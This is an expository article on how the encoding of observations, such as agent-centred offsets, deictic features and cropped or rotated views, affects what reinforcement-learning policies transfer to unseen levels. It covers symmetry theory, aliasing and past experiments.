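# How the encoding of observations affects what a learned policy can transfer

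## Policies, observations and the ways to change what a policy sees

In machine learning, a policy is a learned function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The observation usually represents a situation in a form that a designer chose, such as a camera image, a map from above or a list of coordinates. This form is called the encoding. Designers often choose an encoding early and then keep it. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) suspect that one common convention, measuring coordinates from a fixed corner of the screen, is a holdover from early systems. Experiments are needed to tell whether the choice of encoding matters in situations that the policy never met in training, but a small example shows why it might.

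Suppose a nine-by-nine grid contains one key and one agent, which can move up, down, left or right. The state, written s, is the complete description of the grid at one moment. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write O for the observation function, which turns a state into an observation, and π for the policy, which turns an observation into a distribution over actions. The agent therefore chooses its actions from the distribution π(O(s)). The designer chooses O before training, and training adjusts π.

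Suppose an agent stands in column 2, row 3, and should go right to reach a key in column 5, row 3. One encoding gives the policy both positions as a list of four numbers, (2, 3, 5, 3). Another gives only the key's offset from the agent, (3, 0). A third gives a picture of the whole grid. If the agent and key both move down four rows, the agent should still go right and the offset is still (3, 0), but the list becomes (2, 7, 5, 7) and the coloured squares in the picture move. A policy trained only on row 3 has seen this offset before, but not the new list or picture.

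### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment gives it a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the earliest such algorithms, REINFORCE, which runs an episode, adds up the reward, and shifts the policy's parameters so that the actions of high-return episodes become more probable. Advantage actor-critic methods refine this by comparing each action with the average value of the state, so that only better-than-average actions become more probable. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for the policy, because no table could hold an entry for every possible image. Unlike a table, a network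 returns an action even for states that never came up in training, and which action it returns depends on how the encoded input resembles the ones it was trained on.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with an expert's demonstrations. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) explains that the expert demonstrates the task instead of scoring the agent's behaviour. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning on pairs of observations and demonstrated actions to fit a policy that gives those actions high probability. When the policy runs, one small mistake can lead to a state that no demonstrator visited, where another mistake is more likely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee successful execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy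 encounters. Coverage in turn depends on the encoding. A demonstration on row 3 of the grid also covers row 7 if the policy receives offsets, but not if it receives coordinates.

When the observation is an image, the first layers of the network are usually convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. A three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 down its right column gives a large number wherever the image brightens from left to right, so it detects vertical edges. Gammelli and colleagues describe template matching, a similar operation with a hand-made filter. The filter is a small picture of the object to be found, and the output is a map of how well each region matches it. In a convolutional network,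 training sets the weights, and later layers apply more filters to the maps that earlier layers produce.

Because the same filter passes over every position, a key sets off the same response wherever it lies, and the response moves with the key. This solves part of the problem of the shifted grid. Gammelli and colleagues note that simple template matching does not handle rotation or changes of scale, so a key lying on its side may need a filter of its own. The network must also turn the map of responses into an action. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained a network on grid games. It has three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position on the map. Such a layer does not automatically treat "three cells to the right of the agent" as the same relation on row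 3 and on row 7, so the network has to learn this from examples spread over enough of the grid.

### Levels, tests and the generalisation gap

Zero-shot generalisation is performance in unseen levels, scenes or conditions without any further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise it with a context: a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters that determines the level and stays constant within an episode. Training draws on one set of contexts and testing on another. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and to test on the full range that the generator can produce. With R for the expected return of a policy on a set of levels, the generalisation gap is

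GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels).

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, but other tests deliberately make the two sets differ. In one game from Ye and colleagues, the agent starts in the centre of an open map, fetches a key and takes it to a door. The key and door are both to the agent's left in every training level and to its right in every test level. A policy that had learned only to head left could win every training level but no test levels.

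A small gap can be misleading. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero, and the gap can also be small despite a real failure if the test levels happen to be easier. If one policy wins 90% of training levels and 60% of test levels, and another wins 40% and 38%, the second has a much smaller gap but is much worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. A comparison of encodings needs the training and test figures as well as the gap, because an encoding could narrow the gap merely by making the training levels harder to learn.

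Sample efficiency is a separate measure of how much experience a policy needs to reach a given performance in its training environment. It is easily confused with generalisation because studies of altered training images often report only sample efficiency. A common testbed is the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies must walk, balance or reach, with scores taken after 100,000 or 500,000 steps. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) use the suite in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, but they explain that it cannot be used to study generalisation because it tests a policy in the environment where the policy trained. They use Procgen to study generalisation instead.

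Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, link sample efficiency and generalisation to two different assumptions about altered images. The first is that the altered image still calls for the same action and has the same value, as when the edges are trimmed from a picture with the robot in the middle. This yields more training data from the same experience, but they think it adds too little variety to improve generalisation. The second assumption is about what will change at test time, such as the colour of the background. The designer varies that during training, which can make learning less stable. Faster learning with random crops is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how a policy will perform on unseen levels.

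### Two ways to change the input

A designer can change a policy's input in two ways, and researchers use the same words for both.

The first way is re-encoding, which applies a fixed transformation e to every observation, so the composite becomes π(e(O(s))) in both training and use. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) presents this as one extra line in the training loop that transforms the observation before the policy picks an action.

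The second is augmentation, which alters each training observation by a random amount. Ma and colleagues write it as τ(o; ν), where ν stands for the random parameters. The randomness applies only during training. For example, *CURL* (2020), a method for learning from images, trains on a random 84 by 84 patch of each 100 by 100 pixel frame, taken from one of 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions, but always evaluates on the centre patch.

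Re-encoding reduces the number of distinct training observations, whereas augmentation increases it. Altmann and colleagues make this the main contrast between their method and augmentation. In the example with the key, the agent and key can occupy different cells of the nine-by-nine grid in 81 × 80 = 6,480 ways. Each arrangement has its own coordinate list, but there are only 288 different offsets. Augmentation would keep all 6,480 pictures and add shifted copies of each, and the network would have to learn that the copies belong together, which the offset encoding avoids by merging them in advance. However, re-encoding requires someone to know where the agent is, and the policy cannot recover any information that e discards.

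Three words cause most of the confusion.

| Word | As re-encoding | As augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | A window that follows the agent | A random patch of the image |
| Translation | A shift that puts the agent in the centre | A shift by a random amount |
| Rotation | A turn to the agent's heading, with the action turned back | A turn by a random angle, with the recorded action usually unchanged |

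Altmann and colleagues use both kinds of cropping in one study. Their own method gives the policy a five-by-five window of cells, always centered on the agent and padded with wall cells at the edge of the map. The augmentation they compare it with cuts a random six-by-six patch out of a seven-by-seven maze, and the agent can be anywhere in the patch.

Even the augmentation papers differ on what translation means. Laskin and colleagues place the whole image at random inside a larger empty frame. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) describes a "random shift" that pads an 84-by-84 image with four extra pixels on each side and then crops it back to size at random, so the shift is in practice a small crop. Ye and colleagues move the image until the agent's figure is in the centre and fill the empty part with black. Derstroff and colleagues use "translate" for a test in which they displace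 the scene for policies trained without such displacements.

Mixing up the two meanings does real damage with rotation, because actions have directions too. Suppose the agent faces right and the key is straight ahead. Ye and colleagues turn the view so that the agent faces up, the policy outputs "up", and a final step turns this back into "right" before the game receives it. A random quarter turn during training can put the key above the agent, but the recorded action stays "right" unless someone adds a step to turn it too. Ma and colleagues warn of this error for rotations and flips.

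The distinction between re-encoding and data augmentation is slightly blurred. Ye and colleagues state that they use no data augmentation, yet they also call augmentation a side effect of their transformations, and they start each episode with the agent facing a random direction to stop it from memorising an opening. Their transformation still counts as re-encoding because it always gives the same result for a given state.

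### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that the encoding of observations changes what a policy can transfer, even when the learning algorithm, the network and the training data stay the same. Ye and colleagues made a strong version of this claim in 2020, arguing that deep reinforcement learning does not easily learn general policies from a static view of the whole map, but can do so when the same game is shown from a view centred on the agent. Derstroff and colleagues give the most recent version. They subtract the position and velocity of one chosen object, the anchor, from those of every other object, without changing the policy architecture, the training algorithm or the reward. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, ask the same question about world models, which predict what will happen next. They train the same two learners on global position and direction,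 on distances to nearby obstacles, or on both, and note that moving a scene changes the global coordinates even though the local rules stay the same.

An experimenter comparing encodings can hold the training levels and the number of steps fixed, but little else. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gathers its own data, so an encoding that changes its behaviour also changes the data it learns from. The network may also change slightly. The first test map of Altmann and colleagues has 63 cells and their window has 25, so changing the viewpoint also shrinks the input. Subtracting an anchor keeps the number of values per object the same, so the comparison is cleaner.

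Equal test performance across encodings under these conditions would be the clearest evidence against the claim. Less obviously, it would also count against the claim if test return rose only as much as training return, because the encoding would then make learning easier without narrowing the gap between the two. The claim would also be much weaker if the advantage disappeared once training included many more levels, because the encoding would then be a substitute for data that one could collect.

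If a test only shifts the whole scene, a policy that receives offsets gets the same inputs as before, so its score must stay the same. Such a test is therefore not evidence for or against the claim about transfer, and Derstroff and colleagues treat their own shift test as a check on a theorem. Testing that claim requires levels with new arrangements.

A test of this explanation also needs tasks on which the advantage should disappear. Derstroff and colleagues expect the gain to grow with how often a task repeats the same relative arrangement in different places, and to shrink when the task depends on position in the fixed frame. If the grid game rewarded the agent for standing in the top left corner, for example, the offset to the key would be useless. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the agent must reach a distant enemy before it grows too strong, and a window of five by five cells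 may never show that enemy. If agent-centred encodings helped just as much on tasks like these, the proposed explanation would be wrong, and a more ordinary cause, such as a smaller input, would have to account for the results.

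## What an encoding can guarantee in theory

A policy that receives offsets acts the same way when the whole scene shifts. This requires no training, so it holds even for a policy with random weights. The encoding therefore guarantees consistency, but whether consistency helps depends on the task.

### Symmetry in the policy and in the task

A group of transformations is a set that contains the transformation that changes nothing, an inverse for every member, and the combination of any two members. The four quarter turns of a square grid form a group. In the notation of van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, L_g is the effect of a transformation g on the input of a function f, and K_g is its effect on the output. The function is invariant if, for every g and every input x,

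f(L_g[x]) = f(x),

and equivariant if

f(L_g[x]) = K_g[f(x)].

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which K_g changes nothing. A function that counts the keys on a map is invariant under quarter turns, while one that returns the direction of the nearest key is equivariant, because that direction turns with the map.

For a policy to benefit from either property, the task must have the same symmetry. The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′, and a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. The past matters only through the current state. For van der Pol and colleagues, g is a symmetry of such a process if

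R(L_g[s], K_g[a]) = R(s, a) and T(L_g[s′] | L_g[s], K_g[a]) = T(s′ | s, a).

Their example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a pole. Pushing left when the pole leans left has the mirrored result of pushing right when it leans right, and earns the same reward.

Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, sketch why the two conditions are enough. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return that any policy can get after taking a in s. If actions have certain outcomes, Q* satisfies the Bellman equation

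Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Now write the same equation for the transformed state and action. The reward is the same, the next state is the transformed s′, and the maximum runs over the same actions in a different order. Both versions therefore satisfy one equation, which has only one solution, so Q*(L_g[s], K_g[a]) = Q*(s, a). A best action in s, once transformed, is a best action in the transformed state.

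If the dynamics and the reward share a symmetry, some optimal policy is equivariant under it, but others may not be. For example, when the key lies diagonally from the agent, two moves are equally good, and a policy can choose differently between them in different places without reducing its return. Restricting the policy to equivariant functions therefore does not rule out the best return. If the dynamics or the reward lack the symmetry, the same restriction can rule out every good policy.

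### Merging states without losing the best policy

The formal statement about encodings comes from the theory of homomorphisms, which are maps that simplify a system but preserve its structure. Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* defines one between decision processes. A function f sends each state s to a state of a smaller process, and for each s a function g_s sends the actions available in s to actions available in f(s). The reward for g_s(a) in f(s) must equal the reward for a in s. The probability of moving from f(s) to f(s′) under g_s(a) must equal the total probability of moving from s, under a, to the states that f sends to f(s′).

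Their example is a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal. Cells A and B are mirror images, so going east from A is equivalent to going north from B. The map merges A with B, and "east from A" with "north from B". It can do this only because g_s may rename actions differently in each state, and the grid could not be reduced if "east" had to stay "east" everywhere.

In *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Ravindran (2004) proves that the best return from a state and action equals the best return from their images in the smaller process. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the returns are equal because the rewards are. If they are equal with m steps left, they are equal with m + 1, because the immediate rewards match and the two processes reach states of equal value with equal probability. A procedure called lifting then turns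 an optimal policy for the smaller process into an optimal policy for the original. If the smaller policy gives some action a probability of 0.6, lifting divides that 0.6 equally among all the original actions that g_s maps to it.

A re-encoding can serve as f, and the step that converts the policy's output into a real action can serve as the lifting. If the two satisfy the conditions, the policy can be as good as one that sees everything. But someone has to supply them, and Ravindran and Barto note that finding the smallest image of a given process is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

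### The relative frame

The agent-centred encoding follows from asking which numbers stay the same when someone moves and turns the whole scene. Let p be the position of an object, p₀ the position of the anchor, and φ the anchor's heading, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. Write R(φ) for a rotation by φ. Subtracting the anchor's position removes the dependence on where the scene is, and turning the result by minus the heading removes the dependence on which way it faces:

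q = R(−φ)(p − p₀).

The first component of q is the distance ahead of the anchor, and the second is the distance to its left.

Now turn the scene by an angle α and shift it by b. Each position p becomes R(α)p + b, and the heading becomes φ + α. The new encoding is

R(−φ − α)[(R(α)p + b) − (R(α)p₀ + b)] = R(−φ − α)R(α)(p − p₀) = R(−φ)(p − p₀).

The subtraction cancels the shift and the change of heading cancels the turn, so the result is the original q. Derstroff and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions, and also for velocities, which a shift doesn't change. They use only the subtraction in their Atari games, because the player figures have no heading, but add the rotation in their chasing game, Tag.

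For example, if the agent is at (2, 3) facing up and the key is at (2, 7), with the second coordinate increasing upwards, the difference is (0, 4). Rotating it by −90° gives (4, 0), which means four cells straight ahead. Rotating the whole scene 90° anticlockwise about the origin and then shifting it by (9, 1) puts the agent at (6, 3), facing left, and the key at (2, 3). The difference is now (−4, 0), and rotating it by −180° gives (4, 0) again.

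The policy gets the same input in both scenes, so it gives the same output, "ahead", or (1, 0). If the game accepts only map directions, this output would move the agent to the right in both scenes, which is wrong in both. A final step must therefore rotate the output by the heading, which gives (0, 1), or up, in the first scene and (−1, 0), or left, in the second. With this step, the whole system, from state to map action, is equivariant, while the policy inside it is invariant. Actions such as "turn left" or "go forward" are already relative to the agent and don't need this step.

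The encoding discards only the anchor's position, heading and velocity in the fixed frame. The policy can still recover how all the objects lie relative to each other, because the difference between two objects' q values is the displacement between them, rotated to the agent's heading. Derstroff and colleagues find that the loss does little harm in most of their environments, because static objects serve as landmarks. But landmarks also narrow the guarantee, which covers only motions that move every listed object together. If the agent and key move but a listed wall stays in place, the policy gets an input it may never have seen.

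### Counting what each encoding merges

In a ten-by-ten grid without walls, the agent can stand in 100 cells and face four ways, and the key can lie in any of the other 99 cells, so there are 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 configurations. The agent moves one cell in any direction and then faces the way it moved.

An offset has a horizontal and a vertical part, each an integer from −9 to 9. Excluding (0, 0), there are 19 × 19 − 1 = 360 offsets. If the policy also receives one of four headings, it has 4 × 360 = 1,440 possible inputs. Aligning the offset with the heading merges these inputs in groups of four.

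| Input to the policy | Distinct inputs | No longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Both positions and the heading | 39,600 | Nothing |
| Offset and heading | 1,440 | Where on the map the agent is |
| Offset aligned to the heading | 360 | Also which way the agent faces on the map |
| Five-by-five window aligned to the heading | 25 | Also where the key is, if it lies outside the window |

Subtraction divides the number of inputs by 27.5, and alignment divides it by another four. Neither removes information needed to find a shortest route to the key, which depends only on the offset. Two hundred training arrangements are only 0.5% of the 39,600 configurations, but they could cover up to 200 of the 360 aligned offsets.

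The saving is uneven, though. "One cell ahead" stands for 360 configurations, whereas "nine ahead and nine to the left" stands for only four, one for each heading, with the agent and key in opposite corners. This kind of encoding therefore helps most with close-range behaviour, which recurs all over the map.

The counts are also the number of rows that a table would need, but a network does not store a separate row for each input. Subtracting one coordinate from another is a linear operation, so the first layer of a network could learn it from raw positions. The offset encoding guarantees the subtraction but is not required for it.

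The window reduces the number of inputs another fourteenfold, to 24 visible offsets and one input for "not visible". But the "not visible" input combines 336 offsets and 32,256 configurations, 81% of the total, and these require different moves.

### Aliasing, and what hiding information buys

Two states are aliased if they need different actions but produce the same observation. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) credits this idea, called perceptual aliasing, to Whitehead and Ballard (1991).

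Suppose the policy in the grid has no memory and always gives the same output for the same input. It must then make the same move every time the observation is "not visible". If that move is "ahead", the agent walks to the edge and stays there. If it is "left", the agent goes round a square of four cells, and if it is "back", the agent moves back and forth between two cells. Unless the key comes into view on the way, the agent never finds it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example with an agent looking for a printer, in which every deterministic memoryless policy needs an infinite number of steps on average. Finding the best map from observations to actions is also NP-hard.

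Randomness helps because an agent that moves at random while it sees nothing will eventually come across the key. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs. In the grid, the policy can act deterministically at the 24 visible offsets and needs randomness only for the 25th input.

Memory helps much more. An agent that starts at column 3, row 3 can bring every cell of the grid into its window in 15 moves by going five cells along the row, five up and five back, but it has to remember which leg it is on. According to *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013), random memoryless policies can be arbitrarily better than deterministic ones, but the best of them can still be arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory.

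Hiding information from a policy on purpose can keep it from learning to depend on that information. If a change T to the scene leaves the observation the same, so that O(T(s)) = O(s), then π(O(T(s))) = π(O(s)) for every policy π, and training cannot teach the policy to react to the change. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with touch. A person who grasps an apple by touch alone does much the same at a shop counter as at a kitchen table, because they cannot sense the difference. A policy with a wide camera view could learn to rely on the counter.

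Hsu and colleagues say that a policy generalises to a change T if its expected return stays the same, whether or not its actions do. If only the tablecloth changes, the same actions earn the same return, but if an obstacle is added outside the field of view, the policy acts as before and hits it. They conclude that limited observation can produce useful or harmful invariances, depending on the environment and the task. For example, the five-by-five window makes the policy ignore everything more than two cells away, which helps if distant objects are distractions but hurts if one of them is the key.

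### When the symmetry is false

An encoding also causes aliasing if it builds in a symmetry that the task lacks, even when the agent can see everything.

Gravity is the clearest example of something that breaks rotational symmetry. In a game seen from the side, a key three cells to the right and a key three cells above can both become "three cells ahead" when observations are rotated to match the agent's heading, but the agent can walk to the first and needs a ladder for the second. Here the designer can keep subtracting the agent's position but leave out the rotation. For a robot at a table, turning the scene about the vertical axis preserves the physics, but tilting it does not. Mazouz and colleagues use all rotations and shifts in three dimensions as the symmetry group for simulated block stacking and nut assembly, but their symmetric learner still gets higher returns than the ordinary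 one. This is probably because tilted tables never come up in these tasks, so the false part of the symmetry does no harm.

The offset encoding fails the strict conditions for a homomorphism even on the empty grid, because the map has edges. Moving right in the middle of the map changes the agent's offset to the key, but an agent at the right edge that tries the same move stays where it is, so its offset does not change. The encoding still permits an optimal policy, because no shortest route pushes against an edge. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for an encoding to be harmless. Edges would matter if the task were to escape from a pursuer, because an agent in a corner cannot run directly away and has to move sideways.

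The symmetry is exact on a grid that wraps around, so that leaving on the right means entering on the left. The 100 shifts and four turns combine into 400 transformations, so the 39,600 configurations fall into 39,600 / 400 = 99 classes. The bounded grid needs 360 inputs because "three to the right" and "seven to the left" are no longer the same relation.

Goals that are fixed in the world also break the symmetry. If a robot must pick up a block and drop it in a bin that never moves, the offset to the block is enough until the robot has picked it up, but doesn't help it find the bin afterwards. The designer could add the bin to the list of objects, but this would increase the number of distinct inputs. In the ten-by-ten grid, adding the offset to a post just outside one corner would bring back all 39,600 distinct inputs, because that offset determines both the agent's position and the direction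 it faces.

Ravindran and Barto concede that practical tasks often do not meet their conditions exactly. In one example, an agent must collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach a corridor. The task as a whole has no useful homomorphism, but a partial one that applies only inside the rooms lets the agent learn a single routine for fetching an object and leaving, and use it in all five. Agents that shared this routine learned faster than agents that learned five separate ones. Ravindran also relaxes the conditions to let merged states differ slightly in rewards and transitions, and bounds the resulting loss.

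### When invariance provably lowers error

This shows only that a good policy is still available with the smaller set of inputs, not that a learner does better with those inputs.

Mazouz and colleagues measure the speed of learning by counting the episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the best return by more than a margin ε. For an ordinary learner, a standard upper bound on this count grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The merged process has fewer pairs, so the bound is smaller for a learner that works on it. On a ring of N positions, whose N rotations are all symmetries, the bound falls by a factor of N. On the wrap-around grid, the same argument gives a factor of 400. The result assumes an exact symmetry, episodes of fixed length and a reward function that the learner knows in advance.

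In the experiments, the savings did not follow the ratio of the bounds. On a ring of 5 positions, the ordinary learner needed about 281 steps and the symmetric one 290, so there was no saving. The ordinary learner needed 2.3 times as many steps as the symmetric one on a ring of 20, and 82 times as many on a ring of 40 (about 177,000 against 2,157). Another experiment tested a pure re-encoding, which replaced each state of a Rubik's cube with one standard representative of all its symmetric versions. This raised the success rate from 42.7% to 83.7% on the 5 × 5 cube, but made little difference on the 3 × 3 cube, where the ordinary learner already reached 98.7%. All these figures concern sample efficiency, not zero-shot generalisation.

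Earlier work had proved tighter worst-case error bounds for symmetric models. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) argue that such bounds do not establish a benefit on any particular problem, since ordinary training might find a nearly symmetric solution by itself. They therefore compare actual errors on new examples.

Take any predictor f and average it over the group: apply every transformation to the input, undo it on the output, and take the mean. The result, f̄, is symmetric. Suppose that the true function is symmetric as well, that a transformed input is exactly as likely as the original, and that the noise is independent of the input and zero on average. Then

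error(f) − error(f̄) = the average of ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖²,

where the errors are expected squared errors on new data. The leftover part f − f̄ averages to zero over the group and is therefore orthogonal to every symmetric function, including f̄ and the truth. As in Pythagoras's theorem, its squared size simply adds to the error. Averaging can never hurt under these assumptions, and it strictly helps unless f was already symmetric.

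For linear regression Elesedy and Zaidi calculate how much it helps. With d independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, n training examples, noise of variance σ² and an invariant target, the expected gain for n > d + 1 is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of linear predictors. Let d = 10, n = 31 and σ² = 1. If the target ignores the order of the inputs, dim A is 9 and the gain is 9/20 = 0.45. If it ignores only the sign of one input, dim A is 1 and the gain is 0.05. With 111 examples instead of 31, the gains fall to 0.09 and 0.01. In this setting a symmetry is worth more when it rules out more, and any symmetry is worth less as data accumulate. With too few examples to pin down the predictor, there is a gain even without noise. A follow-up, *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*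 (2021), takes the argument to kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar a new input is to the training examples.

Only part of this applies to a deep policy. The identity for f and f̄ does not require f to be linear, so it holds for a trained network. But it compares the network with its own average, not with a second network trained on different inputs. The formula for the size of the gain covers only linear models and takes the training examples as given, whereas a policy gathers its own. Squared error is also a poor measure of return. A large mistake in an unimportant state may not change the return, while a small one at a ledge may make it fall sharply.

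The theorem also requires the group to be compact, which roughly means that a uniform average over it exists. Rotations and shifts on a grid that wraps around meet this condition. Shifts on an unbounded plane do not, although they are the symmetry behind the plain offset encoding.

The assumption about the inputs is probably the hardest to meet. Zero-shot tests often violate it by design. In the game from Ye and colleagues, for example, the key is to the left in training and to the right in testing. The benefit could then be far larger than the regression formula suggests, because an encoding aligned to the agent's heading can represent a test scene and a training scene identically if they differ only by a half-turn. The benefit could also be zero if the test changes something the symmetry does not cover, such as the number of keys.

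## Experiments with feature encodings

A feature encoding gives the policy a short list of values instead of an image. An experimenter can change the frame of reference for these values and leave almost everything else the same, so feature encodings are well suited to measuring how much the choice of frame helps a learner. Researchers argued for agent-relative features long before anyone cleanly compared them with features in other frames.

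### Objects named by their role

Conventional AI programs of the 1980s gave every object a name and a position, as in "block 213 is at (427, 991)". *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that instead decided what to do from moment to moment, without an explicit world model. It used deictic representations, which pick out an object by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. The course notes *Situated Activity* give the examples "the block I'm pushing" and "the bee on the other side of this block next to me". A rule about "the block I'm pushing" applies to any block the agent pushes, wherever it is. But Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's rules by hand, so the program could not show whether such representations help a learner.

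Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, combined the idea with reinforcement learning. Their agent moved blocks and also chose which blocks to look at. Because it saw only what it attended to, different states often looked the same, and this aliasing destabilised the learning algorithms of the time. They designed an algorithm that could handle aliasing, but only for a restricted class of problems.

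Finney, Gardiol and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2002, in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. They trained agents to pick up a green block after clearing away any blocks on top of it. One agent received a full description, which gave each block's colour, its location, an arbitrary name for it and the name of the block underneath. Two others received deictic descriptions. The "focused" agent saw the colour of the one block it was looking at, whether that block was in its hand, and whether a marker lay on a neighbouring block. The "wide" agent got similar information about every block it had marked.

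Both deictic agents learned worse than the fully informed one, and they fell further behind when Finney and colleagues added another block, even though the deictic encodings looked far better judged by size. The smaller of the two block worlds has only 12 distinct arrangements, but naming the blocks in every possible way turns them into 5,760 states, and a table for the full description would need about 10 billion entries. The focused deictic agent has 512 possible observations, however many blocks there are.

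Part of the trouble was aliasing. An agent looking at a red block cannot tell whether to lift it off the green one or keep searching. Finney and colleagues gave the agents a short history of observations and actions. This helps if the agent has just looked up from the green block, but not if it looked from the table straight to "something red", so no amount of history resolves every case.

The rest of the deictic agents' slower learning came from their actions. They had to move their gaze as well as the blocks, so the best solution took nine steps instead of four, and one random gaze movement during exploration could change what "pick up" would do next. When Finney and colleagues changed "pick up" to take the top block of the stack the agent was looking at, and removed two of the marker actions, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the fully informed agent in the smaller world and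 slightly faster in the larger one.

The study is therefore weaker evidence against relative encodings than its title suggests. Its deictic agents differed from the baseline in how much they saw and what they could do, as well as in how the encoding named things. It also measured learning speed separately in each world and never moved a trained policy to a new one. It does show that reducing the number of distinct inputs can make learning harder if it hides information the agent needs.

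### First-person inputs for a racing car

In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing* (2005), Togelius and Lucas compared first-person and third-person inputs for a simulated toy car. They trained small neural networks by evolution, using a population of 100. In each round, they scored the networks, replaced the worse half with copies of the better half, and then randomly changed the weights of nearly all of them. A network's score was the number of checkpoints it passed in 500 time steps, with five checkpoints per lap.

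The third-person network received the car's position, velocity, speed and orientation on the track. The first-person network received the car's speed, the readings of three sensors that measured the distance to a wall, and the angle to the next checkpoint. After 100 generations, the best third-person networks had an average score of 2.94, or a little over half a lap, and the best first-person networks averaged 13.59. Ten conference delegates who tried the game several times had an average best score of 11.86.

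Togelius and Lucas also evolved networks with slightly varied starting positions and angles. The third-person score fell to 1.84 and the first-person score to 12.4. This is a modest test of robustness, because the networks evolved under the same variation they were tested on and the track never changed. Togelius and Lucas acknowledge that only tests on other tracks could show whether their controllers drive well in general.

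The two networks also had different information. Wall sensors show where the walls are, whereas a network given only the car's position has to encode the track layout in its weights. But when Togelius and Lucas removed the wall sensors, leaving only speed and the angle to the next checkpoint, networks still scored 11.76 from a fixed start and 7.02 from varied ones. With wall sensors but no checkpoint angle, they scored 10.97 and 11.33. Either kind of relative information alone produced most of the gain. Togelius and Lucas suspect that walls make the mapping from map position to steering extremely nonlinear, and that the third-person network also had difficulty rotating coordinates as the car turned.

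### Features that keep their meaning across tasks

Konidaris and Barto study transfer directly. Suppose a robot searches one building and then another. A map of the first building, with numbered rooms and coordinates, is useful for solving the first task but meaningless in the second. A reading from the robot's temperature gauge means the same thing in both. Konidaris and Barto call the description made for one task the problem-space, and the features that keep their meaning across tasks the agent-space.

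Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *Autonomous Shaping*, used agent-space to carry over estimates of reward. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, give detailed results for the task, in which an agent had to manoeuvre a rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target. The agent learned each task in map coordinates, but it also sensed signals from five beacons, one of which was always on the target. From small training tasks it learned to predict value from the beacon signals, and it used those predictions as its starting estimates in a much larger task. An agent without this training needed over 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time, compared with about 70,000 or less after one training task and between 20,000 and 40,000 after six. However, the trained agents did not settle on a good solution in fewer episodes.

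Konidaris and colleagues then deliberately changed what a beacon meant by placing a single one on the target in training and moving it away in the test. Transfer still helped as long as the beacon's position depended more on the target than on chance. When the position was entirely random, the trained agent could take nearly four times as long to find the target the first time. A feature that transfers well can therefore hurt performance when its meaning changes, and the agent's training would not reveal this risk.

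Skills can transfer in the same way. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *Building Portable Options*, tested this in "lightworlds", chains of rooms with locked doors. Keys, locks and open doors give off light of different colours, and the agent has a sensor for each colour on each of its four sides. The problem-space consists of the room number, the agent's coordinates in the room, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Some agents learned three skills (fetching a key, unlocking a door and going through it) from the twelve light readings. Others learned skills from the problem-space and had to relearn them in every world.

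With no earlier experience, agents with light-based skills did about as badly as agents with no skills at all. After five training worlds, they learned a new world almost as fast as agents given perfect skills for that world. Agents with both light-based and problem-space skills did better still. Every agent kept learning in the new world because it could not identify its room from the light readings. These results therefore show faster learning, not zero-shot generalisation.

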